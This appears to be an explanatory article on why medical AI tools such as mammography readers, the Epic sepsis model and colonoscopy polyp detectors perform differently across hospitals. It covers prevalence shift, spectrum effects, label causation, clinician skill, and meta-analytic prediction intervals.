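A hospital with the same scanners and software as the trial can still get different results because its patients differ. If the disease is more or less common there, but the sick and healthy patients each resemble those in the trial, the model keeps its sensitivity and specificity, and a short formula corrects its predictions. If the sick or healthy patients themselves differ, for instance because more of the tumours are small, sensitivity and specificity change too, and no general formula corrects them.

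### Prevalence and the meaning of a flag

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. A share $\pi\,Se$ of all patients are ill and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-Sp)$ are healthy and flagged, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$PPV=\frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se+(1-\pi)(1-Sp)}.$$

For a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the results at three prevalences are:

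| Prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 patients | False flags per 1,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 0.8% | 7.2 | 49.6 | 12.7% |
| 8% | 72.0 | 46.0 | 61.0% |

The first two rows have similar numbers of flags (52 and 57 per 1,000), but a flag in the second row is more than three times as likely to be right. A hospital that only counts flags would not notice this difference.

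Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, ran Transpara 1.7.0, the version used in MASAI, on images from women who had their first screen at a Melbourne service in 2017. Radiologists had found 67 cancers among them, a prevalence of 0.89%. The program gave its top score to 63 of the 67 and to 735 other women, for a sensitivity of 94.0%, a specificity of about 90.2% and a positive predictive value of 7.9%. If there were half as many cancers and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would be about 4%.

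### Correcting a predicted probability

Some models give a probability of disease instead of a bare score, and a change in prevalence makes those probabilities wrong. The correction is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If $x$ is a patient's image and $p$ the prevalence where the developers trained the model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid x)}{P(\text{healthy}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{ill})}{P(x\mid\text{healthy})}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

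The first fraction on the right measures how much more typical the image is of ill patients than of healthy ones. If it is the same in the new hospital, only the last fraction changes. With a new prevalence $q$,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

A prediction of 61% from a clinic with 8% prevalence becomes 12.7% where prevalence is 0.8%, which matches the table. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, traces the formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that banks use it to adjust estimates of how many borrowers will default.

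The formula assumes that ill patients produce the same range of images in both places, and that healthy patients do too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of an outbreak in which one of several diseases with shared symptoms suddenly becomes common. Each disease still causes the same symptoms as often as before, but a patient with the shared symptoms is now more likely to have the spreading disease.

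Many adjustments would make the predictions agree with the new prevalence on average, but some of them produce impossible probabilities. If a model predicts 4% on average and 8% of the patients are ill, doubling every prediction corrects the average but turns 61% into 122%. Rescaling the odds always gives a valid probability. It also leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Tasche uses this as a test, because a real difference in AUC between two settings means that something other than prevalence has changed. An equal AUC does not prove that only prevalence has changed.

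The correction also does not fix a model whose probabilities were already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves an error in the logarithm of the odds the same size. A model that doubles the true odds would predict 76% in the clinic where the true probability is 61%, and after the correction it would predict 23% where the true probability is 12.7%.

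Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image tasks, from chest X-rays to colonoscopy. They trained networks, then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Without correction, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies widened as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the development data no longer gave the best decisions. Adjusting the networks using only an estimate of the new prevalence kept the gap close to zero and reduced wrong classifications by about a quarter on average. Small errors in the estimate did little harm. Of 53 papers that had used the same data since 2020, only one mentioned recalibrating its model.

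These results are good evidence that the arithmetic works with real networks, but weaker evidence that it works in real hospitals. The researchers changed the prevalence by drawing different numbers of images from the same collection, so the ill patients' images were of the same kind in every test set. The formula assumes this, but it may not be true in a hospital. The imbalance in the experiment was also only ten to one, while a breast screening programme has more than a hundred healthy women for each one with cancer.

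### The spectrum effect

A model may find 95% of advanced cancers and only 60% of early ones. Where 70% of the cancers are advanced, its sensitivity is

$$0.7\times 95\%+0.3\times 60\%=84.5\%,$$

and where 30% are advanced it is 70.5%. The model treats each kind of cancer exactly as before, and the prevalence may be identical. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, and Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define the spectrum effect as variation in a test's performance between groups of patients.

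Patient mix also affects specificity. Different diseases often share signs, so people with a condition that resembles the target disease get more false positives than healthy people do. A study that compares obvious cases with obviously healthy people therefore makes a test look too good. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. In one report, which compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In another, which tested the general population, they were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection and the doctor uses that prevalence in both calculations, the first report implies that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second implies 50%.

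Prevalence and spectrum often change together, because many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose is above a fixed value, and measurement errors mostly misclassify people close to that cutoff. In a population with lower glucose overall, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do are more often just above the cutoff, so a test misses a larger share of them. People without diabetes are further below the cutoff, so fewer of them get false positives. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points as prevalence changed in this way. They conclude that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare.

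That tendency has many exceptions. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and either measure.

Sometimes sensitivity and specificity both change, but a flag remains equally strong evidence of illness. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% while the false-alarm rate rises from 8% to 9%, flags are still ten times as common among the ill as among the healthy. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the word "bias" for cases where this ratio changes too. Age, study setting and human papillomavirus infection all affected the sensitivity or specificity of cervical smears among 1,781 women, but not all three affected the ratio.

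### Which way causation runs

Rescaling the odds assumes that the images for each diagnosis stay the same. Castro and colleagues argue that whether to expect this depends on the direction of causation between the image and the label, which is the diagnosis or other answer the model learned to predict.

The argument starts from the idea that knowing how a cause arises doesn't help us predict how it produces its effect. For example, the prevalence of breast cancer depends on women's ages and genes, among other things, while a tumour's appearance on an X-ray depends on anatomy and physics. So when disease causes the image, a hospital may have a different prevalence even though each diagnosis looks the same on its images. When the image causes the label, as it does when a radiologist grades what is visible, the grade for a given image stays the same across hospitals.

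| | Disease causes the image (biopsy result) | Image causes the label (visual grade) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same when the mix of patients changes | The range of images for each diagnosis | The grade given to each image |
| What to do with the predicted probability | Rescale the odds | Leave it alone |
| What neither remedy can fix | The disease looks different (manifestation shift) | Graders apply other standards (annotation shift) |

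Whether to rescale a skin lesion model's predictions for a new clinic depends on what its labels record. Suppose 10% of the lesions in the training data were labelled "melanoma", compared with 1% in the new clinic. If the labels came from biopsies, a prediction of 50% should be rescaled to 8.3%. If they record whether a dermatologist would call the lesion suspicious, a prediction of 50% means that half of dermatologists would do so. They would presumably judge the same picture the same way in the new clinic, however rare such lesions are there, so rescaling would make a correct prediction wrong.

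In practice, the direction can be hard to establish. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report may draw on blood tests as well as the image. Biopsy labels pose a different problem, because doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. The harmless lesions in such a dataset therefore look more alarming than usual, and a model's specificity on them may be a poor guide to its specificity on ordinary moles.

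*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups differences in scanners and in patient populations together as covariate shift, in which the images change but the probability of disease given an image does not. For cancers confirmed by biopsy, this assumption would keep the prediction at 61% when prevalence falls from 8% to 0.8%, although only 12.7% of patients with that prediction would have cancer. Castro and colleagues are right that the assumption suits visual grades much better.

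### When prevalence and severity change together

Their argument is harder to defend for a hospital where the disease is both rarer and milder. Suppose the model from the earlier example, with a specificity of 95%, comes from a clinic where 8% of patients have cancer and 70% of the cancers are advanced. A screening programme wants to use it where 0.8% have cancer and 30% of the cancers are advanced.

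| | Clinic | Screening, predicted by correcting for prevalence only | Screening, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 59.5% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Missed cancers per 10,000 patients | 124 | 12 | 24 |

Because disease causes the image here, the remedy listed in the table is to rescale the odds. This gives a fairly good estimate of how likely a flagged patient is to have cancer, but it understates the number of missed cancers by half. Castro and colleagues would call the change in severity a manifestation shift, and they accept that correcting for one requires strong assumptions about what has changed.

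One such assumption is that early cancers look alike in both places, and so do advanced ones. The programme can then treat "healthy", "early" and "advanced" as three separate labels. If $P(k\mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $k$, and $r_k$ is that label's share of the new patients divided by its share of the old ones, the corrected probability is

$$P^*(k\mid x)=\frac{r_k\,P(k\mid x)}{\sum_j r_j\,P(j\mid x)}.$$

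In the clinic, the model could give two patients the same 50% chance of cancer, split into 10% early and 40% advanced for the first patient, and 40% early and 10% advanced for the second. In the screening programme, the first patient's chance of cancer would be 7.0% and the second's 15.3%. Correcting only for overall prevalence would give both patients 8.5%. No adjustment of a single score can separate them, and Tasche warns that treating the new probability as a function of the old one is a strong assumption.

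Most commercial tools give only a single score, so a hospital usually cannot make this correction for individual patients. It can still predict overall sensitivity from the tool's sensitivity at each cancer stage and the hospital's own mix of stages, though that mix is uncertain because small tumours are the easiest to miss. The direction of causation rules out some corrections, but the others may still fail if the labels are not detailed enough.

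### Breast density, age and ethnic group

Dense breast tissue raises the risk of cancer and also hides tumours. In a population with more dense breasts, prevalence can therefore be higher and sensitivity lower, the reverse of the usual tendency. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a study by Marthe Larsen and colleagues of 200,000 examinations from the Norwegian programme between 2010 and 2021. They ran Transpara 2.1 on images taken half on Siemens machines and half on Hologic machines. The examinations included 1,235 cancers found by screening and 368 interval cancers.

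The AUC was 0.955 among women with the least dense breasts and 0.857 among those with the densest. When Larsen and colleagues left out the interval cancers, the AUC no longer differed significantly between density groups. This is probably because screening finds the cancers that radiologists can see, which are also easier for a program to detect. Interval cancers were about six times as common in the densest group as in the least dense (3.1 versus 0.5 per 1,000 examinations). A hospital that tests a model only on cancers from its screening records could therefore miss the effect of density.

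One such cancer in the Melbourne study was a 29 mm tumour hidden in dense tissue. Transpara gave the examination a score of 7. Both radiologists recalled the woman, whose images also showed an enlarged lymph node. Radiologists also miss more cancers in dense breasts, so such cases do not mean that AI helps least there. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was, if anything, largest among women with extremely dense breasts.

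The density ratings that a hospital would use for reweighting also differed between machines. The program put 6.7% of examinations from Hologic machines in the densest group and 3.3% of those from Siemens machines. Women imaged on the Hologic machines more often lived in cities, so the populations may really differ. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap comes from the equipment.

Evidence on age and ethnic group is more limited. In May 2024, Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer AI* reported a Duke University study that ran a commercial program on the screening images of 4,855 women. Of these women, 27% were white, 26% Black, 28% Asian and 19% Hispanic. All had stayed free of breast cancer for two years, so any flag was a false alarm. False alarms were significantly more likely among Black women than white women, and less likely among Asian women. They were also more likely at ages 71 to 80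 than at 51 to 60, and less likely at 41 to 50.

The study therefore measures specificity alone. A flag can be more likely to be correct in older women even if false alarms are more common, because cancer is also more common at that age. Suppose, using invented figures, that sensitivity is 90% at all ages, specificity falls from 90% in the younger group to 85% in the older group, and prevalence rises from 0.5% to 1%. The share of healthy women called back unnecessarily would rise from 10% to 15%, but the positive predictive value would also rise, from 4.3% to 5.7%.

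### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can quickly kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients, so doctors learned little from an alert.

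Different patients explain only part of the gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports that, according to study co-author Karandeep Singh, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Much of the difference may be what Castro and colleagues call annotation shift.

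A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to IHPI's summary, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 from a review of studies up to August 2025.

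In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train further on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests, and was higher than the first version's (0.65 to 0.84) at every site. For comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

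| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

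The differences in AUC are too large to be chance, so by Tasche's test these hospitals differ in more than prevalence. Adjusting Oregon's positive predictive value for MetroHealth's lower rate of sepsis gives about 9%, less than half of the actual 20%. MetroHealth's patients without sepsis were also easier to tell apart from those with it. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognizing infections patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital, which are more complicated. Each hospital system had trained its own copy of the model, so some of the variation may also come from differences between the copies.

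The same pattern appears within a single health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, without showing doctors the scores. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Over whole encounters, it was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75 than 0.89.

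The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for white patients, and it was 0.92 for Hispanic patients and 0.89 for others. Sepsis was most common in the groups with lower AUCs, and Dutta and colleagues link the variation to sepsis rates. Wong and colleagues likewise found no large differences by race, ethnicity, age or sex at their four systems beyond those associated with sepsis rates.

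Changing the definition of sepsis raised the AUC at Mass General Brigham from 0.85 to 0.94, with the same patients and the same scores. This makes it more plausible that differing definitions explained part of the gap in 2021. It also shows why neither of Castro and colleagues' remedies fits the model neatly. Sepsis causes abnormal blood results, but the usual research definition labels a patient as having sepsis partly because of those results and partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. Editing the record would therefore change the label.

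By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still used the first. All the systems in both 2026 studies had trained the second version on their own patients before testing it, so its good results do not show how well it would do without that training.

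## How the benefit depends on the care that AI is compared with

A trial measures the difference that AI makes to existing care, so a model that makes exactly the same errors at two hospitals can still help more at the one whose clinicians miss more without it. MASAI, for example, measured the gain over double reading, so the comparison would be different in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

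Polyp detection in colonoscopy is the best test of how much the comparison care matters, because it has had the most randomized trials. An endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the colon, then inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one.

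Most trials compare the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 136 gastroenterologists whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer. Nobody yet knows whether finding extra adenomas with AI prevents as much cancer, because most of those adenomas are very small.

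### The same AI with different endoscopists

In a hypothetical example, half of all patients have an adenoma, and the AI detects adenomas in 40% of the patients whose adenomas the endoscopist would have missed. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 30% of patients misses them in another 20%, so the AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points (40% of 20). A more skilled endoscopist who finds them in 45% of patients misses them in only 5%, so the AI raises the rate by 2 points.

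In general, let $\pi$ be the share of patients who have an adenoma, $s$ the share of those patients in whom the endoscopist finds one unaided, and $r$ the share of the missed patients in whom the AI finds one. The detection rate is $\pi s$ without AI and $\pi s+r\pi(1-s)$ with it, so

$$\text{gain}=r\,\pi(1-s),\qquad \text{ratio of the two rates}=1+\frac{r(1-s)}{s}.$$

The gain depends on both the endoscopist's skill and the prevalence of adenomas, but the ratio does not depend on prevalence. A hospital usually knows its detection rate but not how much of it comes from skill and how much from prevalence, and the two can lead to opposite predictions:

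| | Patients with an adenoma | Detection rate without AI | Detection rate with AI | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average endoscopist | 50% | 30% | 38% | 8 points | 1.27 |
| Skilled endoscopist | 50% | 45% | 47% | 2 points | 1.04 |
| Average endoscopist, higher-risk patients | 75% | 45% | 57% | 12 points | 1.27 |

One hospital would gain 2 points from AI and the other 12, although both have an unaided rate of 45%. Reweighting a trial by patient group could account for the higher-risk patients, but not for the skilled endoscopist.

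The example also assumes that the AI finds the same share of missed adenomas everywhere. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that the AI can only mark what the camera shows. If a skilled endoscopist's few misses are mostly adenomas hidden behind folds, the gain will be less than 2 points.

### Forty-eight randomized trials

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and 16 AI products in a network meta-analysis, which compares products indirectly through a shared alternative, here colonoscopy without AI. Ten products raised the detection rate significantly. The three with the strongest evidence were ENDO-AID, with a ratio of 1.26 (95% credible interval 1.14 to 1.40), CADEYE, with 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26), and GI Genius, with 1.15 (1.08 to 1.22).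 The gain was about 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the product.

To help hospitals apply these results, Shinozaki and colleagues multiplied several unaided detection rates by the same ratio. They calculated that GI Genius would find adenomas in 37 more patients per 1,000 where the unaided rate is 25%, and in 75 more where it is 50%. For one product, the upper limit is 1,240 patients with detected adenomas per 1,000 examined, which is impossible. The unaided rates represent different groups of patients, such as people at average risk and people with blood in their stool. If the endoscopists are equally skilled, the ratio should carry over between these groups. But a hospital that reaches 50% because its endoscopists miss very little should expect a smaller gain, although the calculation predicts a larger one.

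Of the 48 trials, 26 took place at a single hospital. When Shinozaki and colleagues excluded these, only GI Genius still had a statistically significant benefit, although most of the other estimates also favoured AI. The three largest ratios for any product (1.75, 1.64 and 1.43) each come from one trial at one Chinese hospital. Unaided endoscopists at those hospitals found adenomas in only 17% to 24% of patients, so they may have been missing many, which could explain the large ratios. But with only one hospital per product, nobody can tell whether the cause was missed adenomas or something else about the hospital.

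### Experienced endoscopists in Europe, Canada and Taiwan

Three trials tested AI where the unaided detection rate was already high. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, with 14 endoscopists who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers had planned for an unaided rate of 18%, based on an early Chinese trial, but the actual rate was more than twice that. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the researchers' own system with ten long-serving examiners in five German practices.

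For *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) chose four centres in Taiwan whose earlier adenoma detection rates ranged from 51% to 71%. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had tested positive for hidden blood in the stool.

| | Patients | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
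| Maas and colleagues, Europe and Canada | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.3) |
| Lux and colleagues, Germany | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Hsu and colleagues, Taiwan | 1,356 | 53.3% | 58.5% | 5.2 (−0.1 to 10.5) |

None of these gains is statistically significant, but all three intervals include a gain of 7 points, which would be an ordinary result in the other trials. The differences among the three results could also be due to chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI fails to help experienced endoscopists. Lux and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm a gain as small as theirs.

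### Routine use

Endoscopists in a trial know that someone is measuring them, and may behave differently in ordinary practice. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues studied ordinary practice in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023). They installed GI Genius in one Stanford outpatient unit for three months, gave the 24 endoscopists only basic training, and let them decide when to use it. The endoscopists used it in 97% of eligible colonoscopies, and their detection rate was 40.1%, compared with 41.8% before.

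Ladabaum and colleagues also compared this change with the change at five units without the AI and found no significant effect (odds ratio 1.14, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). From a starting rate of 41.8%, that interval corresponds to rates of roughly 37% to 53%, so even this study does not exclude the gains seen in trials.

Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same endoscopists in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* and found no sign that distrust explained the trial's negative result. More than 80% were enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy both before and after trying it. Only two endoscopists thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps that they had missed.

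A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a clearer result. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI system GI Genius, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Among the six experienced ones, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

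The less experienced group had also had almost a year of extra practice by the time they used the AI. But after the AI was removed, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

The benefit did hold in other routine settings. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* describes a rural medical centre where a family doctor and two surgeons performed the colonoscopies. Their combined detection rate rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the centre introduced AI, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

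Two randomized trials of GI Genius are more convincing because they were also pragmatic, meaning that the investigators kept conditions close to ordinary practice. *The Efficacy of Real-time Computer-aided Detection of Colonic Neoplasia in Community Practice* (Thiruvengadam, Solaimani and colleagues, 2024) reported on 1,100 American patients, and Shinozaki and colleagues give the detection rates as 42.5% with AI and 34.4% without. COLO-DETECT covered 1,966 patients at 12 British centres, and its rates were 56.6% with AI and 48.4% without. The benefit can therefore persist under ordinary working conditions, even when the unaided detection rate is high.

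### Why the gains differ

Results could vary because of chance, the products, the endoscopists' skill, the patients or how investigators ran their studies. The eleven GI Genius trials in Shinozaki and colleagues' analysis help to assess the first two explanations. They all tested the same product, yet the change in detection rate ranged from a fall of 4 percentage points, in a trial at 17 European centres, to a rise of 15 points at one German hospital. If the true ratio had been the same in all eleven, chance would produce this much variation only about two times in a thousand.

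All eleven trials used the same product, so differences between products cannot explain that variation either, although differences between software versions may have contributed. Nobody can separate the effect of the product from the effect of the setting for the systems that Maas, Lux, Hsu and their colleagues tested, although Lux and colleagues report that their system had matched commercial systems on a common set of test videos.

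The most popular explanation for the variation in AI's benefit is endoscopists' skill. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 trials that attributed much of the variation to unaided detection rates and to how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera. But the unaided detection rate is a poor measure of skill because it also depends on how common adenomas are among the patients. In one Japanese trial, trainees who had done at most 20 colonoscopies found adenomas in 61% of patients without AI, a far higher rate than that of the experts in Maas and colleagues' trial. About half of the Japanese patients had tested positive for blood in the stool, so adenomas were probably much more common among them.

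*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined that trial with four others. The average ratio across the five trials was 1.17, no higher than for endoscopists in general.

Comparing endoscopists within one study reduces the differences between patients, but grouping them by their results in that same study can exaggerate how much AI helps low detectors. Lux and colleagues grouped endoscopists by detection rates in the trial's own control group, and found a gain of 5.9 points among low detectors and 0.9 among the others. An endoscopist whose control patients happened to have few adenomas would be placed in the low group and then seem to improve with AI. Ladabaum and colleagues avoided much of this problem by grouping endoscopists by their detection rates over the previous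 year, and found that AI did not noticeably narrow the gap between the lowest third and the rest.

Hsu and colleagues grouped endoscopists by lifetime experience instead. Junior endoscopists gained 10.1 points with AI and senior ones gained 3.3, but the difference could be due to chance. The Norwegian results point the same way, so skill probably affects the benefit, but how much is uncertain.

In the Taiwanese trial, the benefit also seemed to depend on the patients. Among those with blood in the stool, the detection rate rose from 57.4% to 65.3% with AI, while among the rest it stayed at about 46%. The group with the higher unaided rate gained more, which would be expected if its rate was high because more patients had adenomas. The comparison was exploratory, however, and Spadaccini and colleagues mention other research in patients with blood in the stool that found no significant improvement.

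Better evidence for the mechanism comes from tandem trials, in which each patient has two consecutive colonoscopies and the second reveals what the first missed. Spadaccini and colleagues describe an analysis of six such trials, which found that AI cut the share of missed adenomas by 54%, with little variation between trials. The AI may therefore find a fairly stable share of what endoscopists miss, while the gain in detection rates varies with how much they miss. In Cartwright's terms, the AI's contribution would then carry over to new settings even though its effect on detection rates does not.

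The way investigators run a trial can also create or hide a benefit. Endoscopists necessarily know whether the AI is on, and Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that trial endoscopists may have inspected the colon more carefully when it was. In one study that Spadaccini and colleagues cite, a second observer watched the AI's output while the endoscopist could not see it, and the AI added only 1.1% to the detection rate. This could mean that much of the usual gain comes from changed behaviour, or that endoscopists missed less than usual because an observer was in the room.

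In ordinary practice, endoscopists may instead become less careful after AI is introduced. In a Polish study, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.1% after clinics introduced it. If this happens, the measured benefit depends on whether AI is compared with unaided care before or after its introduction. Suppose that the average endoscopist's unaided rate in the invented example falls from 30% to 24%. The AI then raises the rate to 34.4%, which is 10.4 points above the current unaided rate but only 4.4 points above the rate before the hospital bought the AI.

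A trial that randomizes patients after endoscopists have come to rely on the AI would measure the larger figure, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI needs the smaller one. The Polish result may not be typical, because the Norwegian study found no lasting decline after the AI was removed, and Hsu and colleagues saw no decline in their control group during the trial.

The evidence shows that chance and differences between AI products do not fully explain the spread in results. It does not show how much of the rest is due to clinicians' skill, the patients or how the trial was run, because all three usually change together when a trial is done in a new place.

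### The prediction interval

A hospital can still ask how widely results have varied, even if nobody fully knows why. The confidence interval in a meta-analysis describes uncertainty about the average effect, not this variation. With enough trials, the interval can be very narrow even when the effect is large in some places and absent in others.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each trial has its own true effect, and that these effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If $k$ trials give an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ with standard error $SE$, the 95% prediction interval for the true effect in one more setting is

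$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE^2}.$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the *t* distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Some statisticians use $k-2$, which makes the interval slightly wider. Additional trials shrink $SE$ but not $\tau$, because the differences between settings are real. For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms.

Altal and colleagues' five trials of less experienced endoscopists had a confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.29 and a prediction interval of 0.95 to 1.46. On the log scale, the mean is about 0.16 and the standard error 0.048. The reported intervals imply a $\tau$ of about 0.06, and $t_4$ is 2.78, so the prediction interval is

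$$0.16\pm 2.78\sqrt{0.06^2+0.048^2}=0.16\pm 0.21,$$

which converts back to the reported range, apart from rounding. Consider a hospital whose trainees find adenomas in 40% of patients. The confidence interval would suggest a rate of 43% to 52% with AI, but the prediction interval runs from 38% to 58%. The average benefit is well established, yet this hospital could see none.

Applying the same method to the eleven GI Genius trials gives an average ratio of 1.15, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.23 and a prediction interval of 0.94 to 1.41. These trials had 11,940 patients, almost four times as many as Altal and colleagues', but the prediction interval is only a little narrower. It implies roughly a one-in-thirteen chance that the true ratio in a new setting is below 1.

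Both intervals assume that the new hospital is a random draw from the kinds of places that ran trials. A hospital that knows its endoscopists miss very little should expect a result near the lower end of each interval. Individual hospitals may also vary more than the intervals suggest, because a trial at 12 centres gives only one average, which hides the differences between centres.

### More sites or more patients

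Extra patients at the same hospitals do little to reveal how hospitals differ. Suppose that a trial has $N$ patients, divided equally among $m$ sites whose true effects vary with standard deviation $\tau$. If $\sigma^2/N$ is the part of the variance that comes from chance differences between patients, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

No number of patients can reduce the first term. If the gain in detection rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of 5 points, and about 40% of patients have a detected adenoma, the standard errors are:

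| Sites | Patients in total | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 100,000 | 2.5 points |
| 30 | 10,000 | 1.3 points |

Recruiting ten times as many patients barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 10,000 over 30 sites halves the error. For questions about other hospitals, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of sites than to the number of patients. The same applies to endoscopists. Lux and colleagues had 914 patients but only ten examiners, a small sample of the ways doctors respond to AI.

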